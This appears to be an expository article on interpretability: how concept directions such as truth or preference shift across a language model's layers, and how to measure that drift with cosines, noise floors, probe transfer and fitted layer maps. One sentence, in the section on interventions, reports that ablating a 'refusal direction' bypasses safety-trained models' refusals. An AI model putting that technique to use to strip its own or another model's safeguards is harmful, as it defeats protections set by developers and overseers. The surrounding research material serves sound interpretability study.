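# How concept directions change across a language model's layers, and how to choose which layer to probe

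## Concept directions, probes and layers

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space along which texts with some property differ from texts without it. Researchers have found such directions for truth, sentiment, refusal and many other concepts. They use them to detect a concept while a model is running, and to change the model's output by pushing its activations along the direction or removing the direction from them. A large model has dozens of layers, and searching for the same concept at each layer usually produces a different vector. The choice of layer affects how accurate the detector is, how strongly the intervention acts, and sometimes whether a model looks safe.

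### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text.

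A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is a token's vector on entering layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is the layer's own contribution. (The formula leaves out the earlier tokens, on which the attention block also depends.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer the model multiplies the total by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the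 next token.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and vectors can only be added if they have the same number of coordinates, so the residual stream has $d$ coordinates at every layer. Applying a direction found at layer 10 to layer 20 therefore won't raise a software error, but the direction may not pick out the same concept there.

A concept's direction can change across layers, although there is a decent argument that it should persist. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the residual stream stays there until a later layer deletes it. If layer 8 adds a vector that marks a statement as true, and no later layer interferes, that vector is still part of the sum at layer 30. But later layers do interfere. Elhage and colleagues also report hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space by adding the negative of what is already there. A layer can also take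 a feature that lies along one direction and add a more processed version of it along another. Belrose and colleagues note that a network may represent a feature differently at different layers, which they call "representational drift". They found that the overall pattern of variation in the activations becomes less similar the further apart two layers are.

Individual coordinates have no guaranteed meaning. In theory, you could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model with identical outputs but entirely different coordinates. In practice, some coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute these outliers to Adam, a standard training algorithm. The freedom to rotate does not explain why concept directions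 drift across layers, because the rotation must be the same at every layer for the layers' outputs to add correctly. In an experiment more relevant to drift, the same authors trained a transformer with a different random rotation at each point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. It performed about as well as an ordinary one, so layers evidently do not need to compute in a common coordinate system.

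Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that transferring a direction from one layer to another requires an explicit map between the two spaces and some reason to believe the map is correct, even if the spaces have the same dimension. Applying a layer-10 vector unchanged at layer 20 assumes that the map is the identity.

### Two ways to find a direction

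True and false statements will serve as a running example. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of simple claims such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). They ran each statement through models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family and saved the residual stream at the final punctuation mark, using layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter model. This represents each statement as a point in $d$-dimensional space. When the points are plotted along the two directions in which they vary most, the true and false statements form visibly separate clouds.

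The simplest way to get a direction out of two clouds is to subtract their centres:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the mean activation of the true statements and $\mu^-$ is the mean activation of the false ones. $\theta$ is called the difference-in-means direction, or "mass-mean" in some papers. To classify a new statement with activation $x$, one subtracts the overall mean of the data from $x$ and takes the dot product with $\theta$. If the result is positive, the statement is classified as true.

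The other common method is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation. With logistic regression the probe has the form

$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the correct labels get high probability. The probe's decision boundary is a flat surface between the clouds, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines the "truth direction" as exactly this perpendicular.

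The two methods generally give different vectors, even at the same layer and from the same data. Marks and Tegmark explain that this happens when the statements also vary in a feature unrelated to truth, and that feature's direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts $w$ to keep the unrelated variation from affecting the score, while difference in means does not. They prove that if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of how coordinates vary together), logistic regression arrives at $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\theta$. For example, if two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the class means differ only in the first, so that $\theta = (1, 0)$, then $w \propto (1, -0.8)$, which is about 39 degrees from $\theta$.

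A difference vector and a probe's weights can point in different directions without either being wrong. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates representation vectors, which make up the activation when a feature is present, from probe vectors, which recover the feature from the activation. In its example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but both features can be recovered perfectly because each probe vector is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. Yao and colleagues add that the two kinds of vector respond differently to a change of coordinates. If every activation $x$ becomes $Ax$, a difference vector $\theta$ becomes $A\theta$, but probe weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$. These rules agree under a pure rotation but not under uneven stretching. Comparisons between layers should therefore use one method throughout, so that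 differences between methods aren't mistaken for drift.

Each direction is also an estimate from a finite sample. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits its difference-in-means probes to 1,600 sentences at a time and repeats each fit on 100 random subsets. Two such fits at the same layer will differ slightly, so a difference between layers is evidence that the direction has changed only if it is larger than the difference between fits at the same layer.

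### Measures and interventions

Cosine similarity compares two directions regardless of their length:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In high dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 coordinates, two random directions typically have a cosine of around ±0.016, so a cosine of 0.4 is far from chance even though it may look like weak agreement.

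A probe's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, $P(s(x^+) > s(x^-))$. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it needs no decision threshold. A probe with a badly chosen threshold can have an accuracy near 50% and an AUROC near 1.

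Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream during a run, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Directional ablation removes the component along the direction, $x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give an example of each in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction makes a model write text of the opposite sentiment, and projecting a "refusal direction" out of every component's output bypasses safety-trained models' refusals. The length of $v$ affects steering but not ablation. Yao and colleagues note that the residual stream's norm grows over the forward pass, so adding the same $\alpha v$ makes a larger change relative to the residual stream at an early layer than at a late one.

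The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

(LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model performs before the output step.) The lens gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all its remaining layers, but this can be misleading. In Belrose and colleagues' example, the lens gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, and for two other models its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. They attribute part of this to drift, since $W_U$ fits the final layer's representations and not the earlier ones. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that even where the lens works, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

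Since models have different numbers of layers, comparisons between them use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. For example, layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is linear, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version. For instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak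 version is nearly unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is just one of the features that aren't linear.

Their remedy is to define the claim for a specific model $M$, location $l$ inside it, feature $f$ and distribution of inputs $D$. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ predict it from the activations at $l$ with an average error below a stated tolerance. Choosing the feature takes as much care as choosing the location. Linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying stones as white or black, but 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours".

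This definition doesn't relate the $W$ at one layer to the $W$ at another. A concept could satisfy it at all 40 layers of a model even if its direction rotated by 90 degrees between the first and the last. Looser statements of the hypothesis don't guarantee a constant direction either. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) states it for one fixed layer, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions drift across layers as one way that practice departs from the ideal. According to Lee and colleagues, the best-known theoretical derivations of linear structure apply only to the final layer, whereas experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. There is no settled explanation for this mismatch.

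### Persistence, rotation and fragmentation

If the hypothesis leaves the matter open, a concept's direction could do one of three things as depth increases.

A concept direction could keep roughly the same orientation over many layers. A probe trained at one layer would then work at neighbouring layers without retraining, and choosing a layer would mostly mean finding where the signal is strongest relative to the noise.

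A concept's direction may rotate across layers, so that the concept stays linearly readable at each layer but along a different vector. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports both rotating and stable directions in the same four models. For most of its steering directions, the absolute cosine between versions of the same direction fell from about 0.5 at two layers apart to nearly the random level at eight. One direction, built from a risk-taking persona, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. When a direction rotates, a probe can be excellent at the layer it was trained on and useless a few layers later. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes a single-layer probe as capturing "only a slice" of the direction's trajectory across layers. Averaging the vectors over layers doesn't solve this, because the average of near-perpendicular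 vectors resembles none of them.

The concept could also split into parts, so that no single direction accounts for it across layers, even one that rotates from layer to layer. A good probe score at one layer is most misleading in this case, because the probe has found something that tracks the label on the test data but may miss other forms of the concept that the model represents elsewhere.

It is easy to confuse rotation, where one direction gradually turns across layers, with fragmentation, where one feature gives way to another. Marks and Tegmark plotted city statements together with their negations ("The city of … is not in …") at several layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements separated along the same axis in both sets but in opposite directions, so true statements of one kind lay at the same end as false statements of the other. The two axes were perpendicular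 in deeper layers and lined up in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers may represent something like close association between a city and a country, which correlates with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France", and that a more general truth feature dominates only later. If so, a researcher who used only affirmative statements might see one direction gradually turning when one feature had replaced another. If the dataset had equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the difference between the means of true and false statements would largely cancel out in the early layers. The plots come from one model and show only the most prominent variation, so they do not rule out a weaker common truth direction in the early layers.

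### Detecting, intervening and explaining

The right layer also depends on what the direction is for. A detector needs only a correlation, so any layer will do if its scores separate the examples reliably on new data. An intervention works only if later layers respond to the change. Explaining the model's behavior requires finding where the concept arises and what the model then does with it, and studying a single layer is seldom enough for that. Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between the formation of a representation, which probes can test, and its use, which requires an intervention to test. Ferrando and colleagues stress that a probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model uses the information.

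Results on truth directions support this even when the layer is held fixed. Marks and Tegmark took directions from the city statements and used them to flip LLaMA-2-13B's true/false labels on a different dataset, of Spanish words and their English meanings. They scored the effect so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant that the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones, or the reverse. The difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for the opposite. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two kinds of probe classified these statements about equally well. The difference in scores nearly disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model. A difference-in-means direction from a dataset of likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70 and 0.54, possibly because truth and probability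 are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements.

Such mismatches can arise in more ways when comparing layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* warns that the layer where a probe scores highest may be the one where the example sentences differ most in surface form, not the one where the model stores the concept. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) maps the ranges of layers where a concept's examples separate most clearly, but explicitly does not treat that separation as causal importance, because the causally important layers can lie entirely outside those ranges. The best layers for reading and for steering do sometimes coincide. One study in Lee and colleagues' survey tested six concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, and found that layer 15 of a 28-layer model was best for both. But a probe's AUROC of 0.99 at layer 15 would not show whether that layer had computed the concept or carried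 it forward from layer 9, or whether later layers used it.

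## Measuring how far a direction moves between layers

To measure drift, a researcher extracts a concept's direction at every layer, using the same method, examples and token position each time. The researcher then computes the cosine between the directions for every pair of layers and compares those cosines with controls. The comparison with controls is the hard step, because a cosine of 0.7 can mean a large turn in one dataset and no turn in another.

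### From examples to a matrix of cosines

The texts and the token position must be the same at every layer, or a difference between layers could reflect a difference between texts. The choice of position also matters. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built directions for mathematical concepts such as "ring" and "metric space" in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At the last token of a text, these directions separated a concept's texts from all the others with an average AUROC of about 0.5 before the first layer and 0.72–0.79 through most of the network. With activations averaged over all tokens, the AUROC was already 0.90 before the first layer, largely because the words alone identify the topic. A direction built from averaged tokens could therefore look stable across layers just because information about the vocabulary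 persists.

Labelling errors are harder to notice. *Geometric Evolution Maps* describes a dataset in which about 72% of the pairs for the concept of exfiltration had their positive and negative labels swapped. If the swapped pairs were otherwise like the rest, the measured difference at every layer would be 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the true one, so it would point the opposite way and have less than half its true length. Because the same factor applies at every layer, the cosines between layers would barely change.

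The second step gives one vector per layer, $\theta_\ell = \mu^+_\ell - \mu^-_\ell$. A study of many concepts must also choose what to subtract from each concept's mean, and a poor choice can hide drift. When Gangloff subtracted the mean of a single set of generic mathematical texts, the average cosine between different concepts' vectors was 0.68–0.79. The vectors shared a large component, so comparisons across layers would mostly have measured how that component changed. Subtracting the average over all the concepts instead, called centring, brought the average cosine to about zero.

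The third step fills in a table of cosines:

$$C_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i, \theta_j)$$

For a 32-layer model, this is a symmetric 32 × 32 matrix with ones on the diagonal. If the direction turns steadily, the values fall with distance from the diagonal. A square block of high values marks a range of layers that share a direction, and a sharp edge on the block marks a sudden turn.

A single number summarizing the matrix can depend on how many layers the range spans. *Geometric Evolution Maps* found a correlation of −0.53 between the number of layers spanned and the cosine between the first and last layers. The largest turn in any single step had almost no correlation with the span (−0.07), so it is safer for comparing ranges of different lengths.

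### Why difference-in-means directions drift

Averaging the residual-stream update $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell$ over the positive examples, averaging it over the negative examples and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\theta_{\ell+1} = \theta_\ell + \Delta_\ell, \qquad \Delta_\ell = \text{mean}_+(F_\ell) - \text{mean}_-(F_\ell)$$

The difference between the class means at the next layer equals the difference at this layer plus the difference in what the layer adds, on average, to each class. This is exact however complicated the layer is, because averaging and subtraction are linear. Anything the layer adds equally to both classes cancels, so a layer can change the activations a great deal without moving the direction.

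How far the direction turns depends on the relative length of the update, $r = \lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert / \lVert\theta_\ell\rVert$, and on the cosine $c$ between the update and the current difference:

$$\cos(\theta_\ell, \theta_{\ell+1}) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}$$

If $c = 1$, the difference grows longer but doesn't turn. If a class difference has length 10 and a perpendicular update of length 5 is added to it, the new difference has length $\sqrt{125} \approx 11.18$. Its cosine with the old one is 10/11.18 = 0.894, a turn of about 27 degrees.

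Suppose every later update is perpendicular to everything before it and again half as long as the current difference. Each layer then multiplies the cosine with the starting direction by 0.894, so after ten layers the cosine is $0.894^{10} \approx 0.33$, an angle of about 71 degrees. If the updates stayed at length 5 instead of growing with the difference, the cosine after ten layers would be $10/\sqrt{350} \approx 0.53$.

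Ten turns of 27 degrees move the direction only 71 degrees in total here because each turn is towards a new dimension. Ten turns the same way in one plane would rotate it by 270 degrees, and turns that alternated back and forth would return it to where it began. The cosines between adjacent layers therefore don't determine the total drift, so the full matrix of cosines is worth computing.

In this example, the class difference is about 30.5 long after ten layers, and its component along the original direction still has length 10. The cosine has fallen because later layers have added other differences between the classes. Some of these may be refined versions of the concept, and others may be consequences of it, such as preparation to output "true" instead of "false". The dot product $\theta_j \cdot \hat\theta_i$, where $\hat\theta_i$ is the early direction scaled to length 1, measures the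 length of the original component and so shows whether later layers have removed it. In the example, the dot product stays at 10 while the cosine drops by two thirds.

### Controls for chance and for noise

The weakest control is the cosine between random directions, which in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. In the two models Gangloff studied most closely, this level is 0.017 and 0.014. A cosine well above it shows that two vectors are related somehow, but this test is easy to pass, since even the uncentred vectors of unrelated mathematical concepts had cosines about 40 times the random level.

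Pseudo-concepts are a stricter control. Gangloff made 20 of them, each by drawing 90 texts at random from the pooled collection and extracting a direction at every layer as if the texts shared a concept. For both real concepts and pseudo-concepts, the directions had a cosine of 0.88–0.90 between adjacent layers, and their similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. Gangloff concludes that the drift is a property of the residual stream and not of the concepts.

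The additive equation explains how this can happen, because it applies to the difference between any two groups of texts, even a difference that arose by chance. A cosine of 0.9 between adjacent layers is therefore no evidence that a model is preserving a concept. Better evidence would be that the concept's direction persists across more layers than the directions of pseudo-concepts built from the same number of texts.

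The noise floor is for the opposite question: how high would the cosine be if the direction had not moved? To measure it, one splits the examples in half at random, extracts a direction from each half at the same layer, and takes the cosine between the two. Each estimate is the true difference $\theta$ plus sampling error. In high dimensions, the errors from two independent halves are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $\theta$, so they lengthen both vectors without adding to the dot product. If the squared error is $s/n$ with $n$ pairs per estimate, the expected cosine is roughly

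$$\rho(n) = \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + s/n} = \frac{1}{1 + k/n}, \qquad k = \frac{s}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

Measured floors vary widely. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports 0.966 to 0.975 on seven models from six families, but only 0.760 on Google's small Gemma-2-2B model. Gangloff found about 0.70 in the middle layers for centred mathematical concept vectors.

A model can represent a concept and still have a low floor. On Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on half of the pairs classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999. According to *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the difference between the two members of a pair is spread over many more dimensions in this model, so the mean takes more pairs to settle. The remedy for a low floor is therefore more pairs. A fit of the formula above gave a median $k$ of about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2. Reaching a floor of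 0.95 requires $n = 19k$, which is about 930 pairs for Gemma-2-2B and 63 for GPT-2. The Gemma figure is an extrapolation, and a separate pilot gave a $k$ closer to 81.

Comparing split halves measures only the error from drawing a finite sample. Changing the source of the data can move a direction further. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a linear probe on Gemma-3-27B to predict how strongly the model prefers one task to another, using tasks from five datasets. They then retrained the layer-32 probe five times, leaving out a different dataset each time. The retrained probes' cosines with the original ranged from 0.705 to 0.959. A cosine of 0.7 between two layers would be weak evidence of drift if dropping one dataset can lower the cosine that much within a single layer.

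### Using the right floor

Gangloff's adjacent-layer cosines of 0.88–0.90 are above the noise floor of 0.70 for the same vectors, so 0.70 can't be the cosine to expect without drift. The floor is lower partly because each half contains only half the texts. By the formula above, two independent estimates from the full number of texts would have a cosine of about 0.82. The rest of the gap probably comes from using the same texts at every layer. An accidental difference at layer 10 carries over to layer 11, so the two estimates share much of their error. The pseudo-concepts, which contain little besides accidental differences, show how well such errors persist across layers.

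For a fair comparison, one can take layer $i$'s direction from one half of the data and layer $j$'s from the other. If the direction has not moved, the expected cosine is then

$$\sqrt{\rho_i \, \rho_j}$$

where $\rho_i$ and $\rho_j$ are the noise floors at the two layers. Dividing the observed cosine by this quantity gives an estimate of what it would be without sampling error.

The formula also shows that using the strongest layer's floor to judge a comparison with a weak early layer makes noise look like drift. The floor is high at the strongest layer because the class difference there is large relative to the error. Suppose the floor is 0.97 at that layer and 0.50 at an early layer. Even if the true direction were identical at both, directions estimated from separate halves of the data would have a cosine of only about 0.70. A researcher who compared this with 0.97 would wrongly report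 that the direction had turned by about 46 degrees.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* measured its floors at each concept's strongest layer and acknowledges the problem. It found an average cosine of 0.285 between the two ends of a range of layers, but argues that noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap between that and 0.97. The formula supports this, because noise alone would produce 0.285 only if the floor at the early layer were about 0.08, or even lower because the study used the same pairs at both ends.

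### What a cosine can hide

*Geometric Evolution Maps* discards the sign of every cosine by taking its absolute value, reasoning that a direction's sign only reflects which class the researcher calls positive. It notes that a complete reversal then registers as no rotation. The reasoning is weaker for comparing layers than for comparing datasets, because the same labels apply at every layer. Swapping the class names flips both vectors and leaves their signed cosine unchanged. A clearly negative cosine therefore marks a real reversal, in which later layers have added a larger difference in the opposite direction. A probe carried across such a reversal could rank examples backwards, with an AUROC near 0 instead of near 1.

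Some methods, such as principal component analysis, return an axis with an arbitrary sign at each layer. One can use the labels to orient every axis before comparing them, which is better than discarding the sign by taking the absolute value of each cosine. Absolute values also prevent disagreements from cancelling. For example, cosines of +0.4 and −0.4 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 0.4.

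A few large coordinates can also dominate the cosine. Suppose one coordinate equals 50 in both vectors, while the remaining coordinates have a combined length of 30 in each vector and are unrelated. The cosine is 2,500/3,400, or 0.74, but without that one coordinate it would be close to zero. Subtracting one class mean from the other removes the part of a large coordinate that both classes share, but not the part that differs between them. Recomputing the matrix without the few largest coordinates, or after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, is a useful check. If the cosines change sharply, the apparent stability depended on only a few coordinates.

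Trained probes have a further problem, because their weights depend on the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ as well as on the class difference. In the earlier example, a class difference of (1, 0) and a correlation of 0.8 gave logistic regression weights proportional to (1, −0.8). If the class difference is still (1, 0) at the next layer but the correlation is −0.8, the weights become proportional to (1, 0.8). The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.22, an apparent turn of 77 degrees, although the concept's direction has not moved.

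Neuroimaging researchers face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. They call the weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. Multiplying by the covariance converts a filter into a pattern:

$$a = \Sigma w$$

Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example, both filters convert to patterns that are multiples of (1, 0), so the cosine between the patterns is 1. Someone who wants to know whether the concept's direction has moved should compare patterns, or use difference in means from the start.

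Gilg and colleagues found that probes at a single layer can have dissimilar weights but function similarly. They trained separate preference probes on Gemma-3-27B under seven personas, including the default assistant, a mathematician and an "evil" character. The cosine between different personas' probe weights averaged 0.09, with a maximum of 0.31. Yet when they applied one persona's probe to another's activations, its predictions correlated with the second persona's preferences at about 0.44 on average. They attribute the low cosines to many sets of weights doing the same job, which is plausible because each probe had more weights (5,376) than training tasks (4,000).

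The last problem is how to compare two concepts across a band of layers. One can compute their cosine at each layer and average the results, or average each concept's vectors over the layers and take one cosine. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found that the two results differed by a factor of about eight. They recommend the first method, because the second averages vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

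With nine layers, the dot product of the two averaged vectors contains 9 terms that compare the concepts at the same layer and 72 that compare them at different layers. If those 72 terms were all zero and each vector had length 1, the second procedure would give the average of the signed same-layer cosines. In practice, the 72 terms can add up and distort the result even when each is small, and same-layer cosines of opposite sign cancel. Kocielnik and colleagues averaged absolute cosines, which cannot cancel, so differences in sign may account for some of their eightfold gap.

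### Cross-layer transfer

Cross-layer transfer measures whether a direction still works at another layer. One trains a probe at layer $i$, applies it unchanged to the activations at layer $j$, and scores it against the labels:

$$T_{ij} = \text{AUROC}(w_i^\top x_j)$$

Gilg and colleagues computed a matrix of this kind for their preference probes, using correlation instead of AUROC because preference strength is continuous. They describe cosine as measuring whether two weight vectors point the same way, and transfer as measuring whether they give the same predictions. Their cosine and transfer matrices showed similar blocks, but the two needn't agree in general.

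Transfer depends on how large the class difference is along the old probe's direction compared with the noise along that direction:

$$d'_{ij} = \frac{w_i^\top \theta_j}{\sqrt{w_i^\top \Sigma_j w_i}}$$

The ten-layer example shows that a probe can transfer well between layers even when the cosine between their directions is low. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 in every direction at both layers. The first layer's probe has a separation of 10/5 = 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Applied ten layers later, it still scores 0.92 because the original component of length 10 is intact, even though the cosine between the two directions is 0.33. The later probe, applied at the first layer, picks up only 3.3 of the early difference's length and scores about 0.68. Cosine is symmetric, so it cannot show this difference between transferring forward and backward.

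Real noise tends to grow with depth, so forward transfer will often be worse than in the example. A poor score at layer $j$ may also mean that the concept is weak there, so $T_{ij}$ needs to be compared with $T_{jj}$, the score of a probe trained at layer $j$ itself. If $T_{jj}$ is high and $T_{ij}$ is low, the concept is still readable at layer $j$, but no longer along the direction from layer $i$. Accuracy is less suitable here because the average activation can shift between layers, making the old probe's threshold wrong.

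### Relations among many concepts

Relational similarity measures how well the directions for many concepts keep their positions relative to one another. It is the correlation between the cosines of every pair of concept directions at layer $i$ and the cosines of the same pairs at layer $j$. If all the directions rotated together between the two layers, each could have a low cosine with its own direction at layer $i$ while the relational similarity remained at 1.

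Gangloff found a relational similarity of 0.98–0.99 between layers, much higher than the cosine between any one concept's vectors at those layers. Kocielnik and colleagues reached a compatible result for steering directions related to risk-taking, built in several ways. The pair of direction types they compared explained 60% of the variation in the cosines, and layer depth explained 4.5%.

The relations between concepts may stay stable across layers because texts about related concepts, such as groups and rings, share vocabulary, which is the same whichever layer is probed. Gangloff also built vectors from word counts alone, and these reflected how closely mathematical concepts are related at least as well as the language model's vectors did. Relational similarity can also miss a change in one concept's relations to the others. Among 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and any one concept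 appears in only 99 of them, so its movement would hardly affect the correlation. Correlating each concept's own 99 cosines between layers would reveal it.

### Fitted maps between layers

A fitted layer map tests whether one transformation accounts for the drift of many concepts. The researcher finds the matrix $M$ that best carries a set of concept directions from layer $i$ to layer $j$, usually allowing only rotations and reflections:

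$$\min_{M} \sum_{k \in \text{train}} \lVert M\theta_i^{(k)} - \theta_j^{(k)} \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } M^\top M = I$$

$M$ is then tested on how well it predicts the layer-$j$ directions of concepts left out of the fit. A good fit on the training concepts would prove little, because a matrix for a 4,096-dimensional space has almost 17 million entries and, if it weren't restricted to rotations and reflections, could match a hundred unrelated directions exactly. The baseline is the identity map, which leaves each direction unchanged.

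Gangloff fitted such maps on 75% of the concepts and tested them on the rest. For adjacent layers, the predicted and actual directions had a cosine of 0.94–0.98, compared with 0.87–0.96 when the direction was left unchanged (the identity map). For layers four apart, the cosines were 0.79–0.91 with the fitted maps and 0.58–0.79 with the identity. The fitted maps did better on all four models, so much of the drift was common to all the concepts. This partly provides the justification that Yao and colleagues require for moving a direction between layers. If a map passes this test, one could expect it to give a better direction for a new concept at another layer than using the original direction unchanged.

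High relational similarity alone would not have established this. Suppose each concept's direction gains its own perpendicular update, half as long as the direction itself and unrelated to any other concept's. All the cosines between concepts shrink by the same factor of 0.8, so the two lists correlate perfectly. But the directions share no common rotation, and no map could predict the update of a concept it was not fitted on. For that concept, the best map could only reach a cosine of 0.894, which the identity already gives.

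Gangloff cautions that using the same texts at every layer can inflate both the relational similarity and the success of the map, because all the layers share the texts' sampling error. Extracting the layer-$i$ directions from one half of the texts and the layer-$j$ directions from the other would remove this inflation, but it would also make the vectors noisier.

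## What the measurements show: persistence, rotation and fragmentation

Researchers have found persistence, rotation and fragmentation in language models. Probes for numbers and for the state of a Sudoku grid work across many layers without retraining. Directions for mathematical concepts and for risk-taking rotate quickly and keep little of their original orientation after eight to ten layers. Preference probes change direction in the first half of the network and then hold fairly steady. The evidence for fragmentation comes mostly from tracking the individual features that make up a model's activations, and the tracking method can itself split one feature into several.

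The findings of persistence and rotation conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The number and Sudoku studies tested whether probes transfer between layers, while the mathematics and risk-taking studies computed cosines between directions from different layers. A probe can transfer well even when the cosine is low.

### Probes that work across layers

Numbers are the clearest case of persistence. Language models represent a number partly through periodic signals. As the number grows, the activation's coordinate along certain directions rises and falls like a sine wave, and several waves of different frequencies together identify the number. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, designed a probe around this structure. For each integer $r$ from 0 to 999, it computes

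$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j r)\,(Wx)_j$$

where each row of $W$ measures the activation $x$ along one direction, and training sets the amplitude $a_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and frequency $f_j$ of the wave attached to that direction. The integer with the highest score is the probe's answer.

They trained one such probe for each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model, using numbers in ordinary sentences, and tested each probe on all the other layers. The probes transferred to near and distant layers alike, except for the first and last. They also trained probes on every layer but one and tested them on the layer left out. Accuracy was close to 100% at all the intermediate layers of six models from three families.

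These results are weaker evidence about any single direction. The probe combines up to 100 waves, so it can still pick out the right integer if some of the directions drift. Training on many layers at once also favours whatever the layers have in common, even if the best directions at each layer differ. The probe also reads the number's own token, whose identity was in the residual stream from the start. Štefánik and colleagues attribute the consistency mainly to the residual stream carrying information forward. A concept that the model has to work out from several tokens is not in the stream from the start.

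Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions until it solved 97.5% of unseen grids. They then trained 243 linear probes, one for each combination of a digit and a row, column or box, to tell whether the digit was already there. Probes from layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly between those layers, while probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the model has not yet formed the representation in the early layers, which would explain the failure without any rotation of the concept's direction. They support this with an intervention that changed the activations along the probe directions to indicate that a digit was already present. The logit of the move the model would have made fell at every layer, with the largest average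 drop, about 25, at layer 4.

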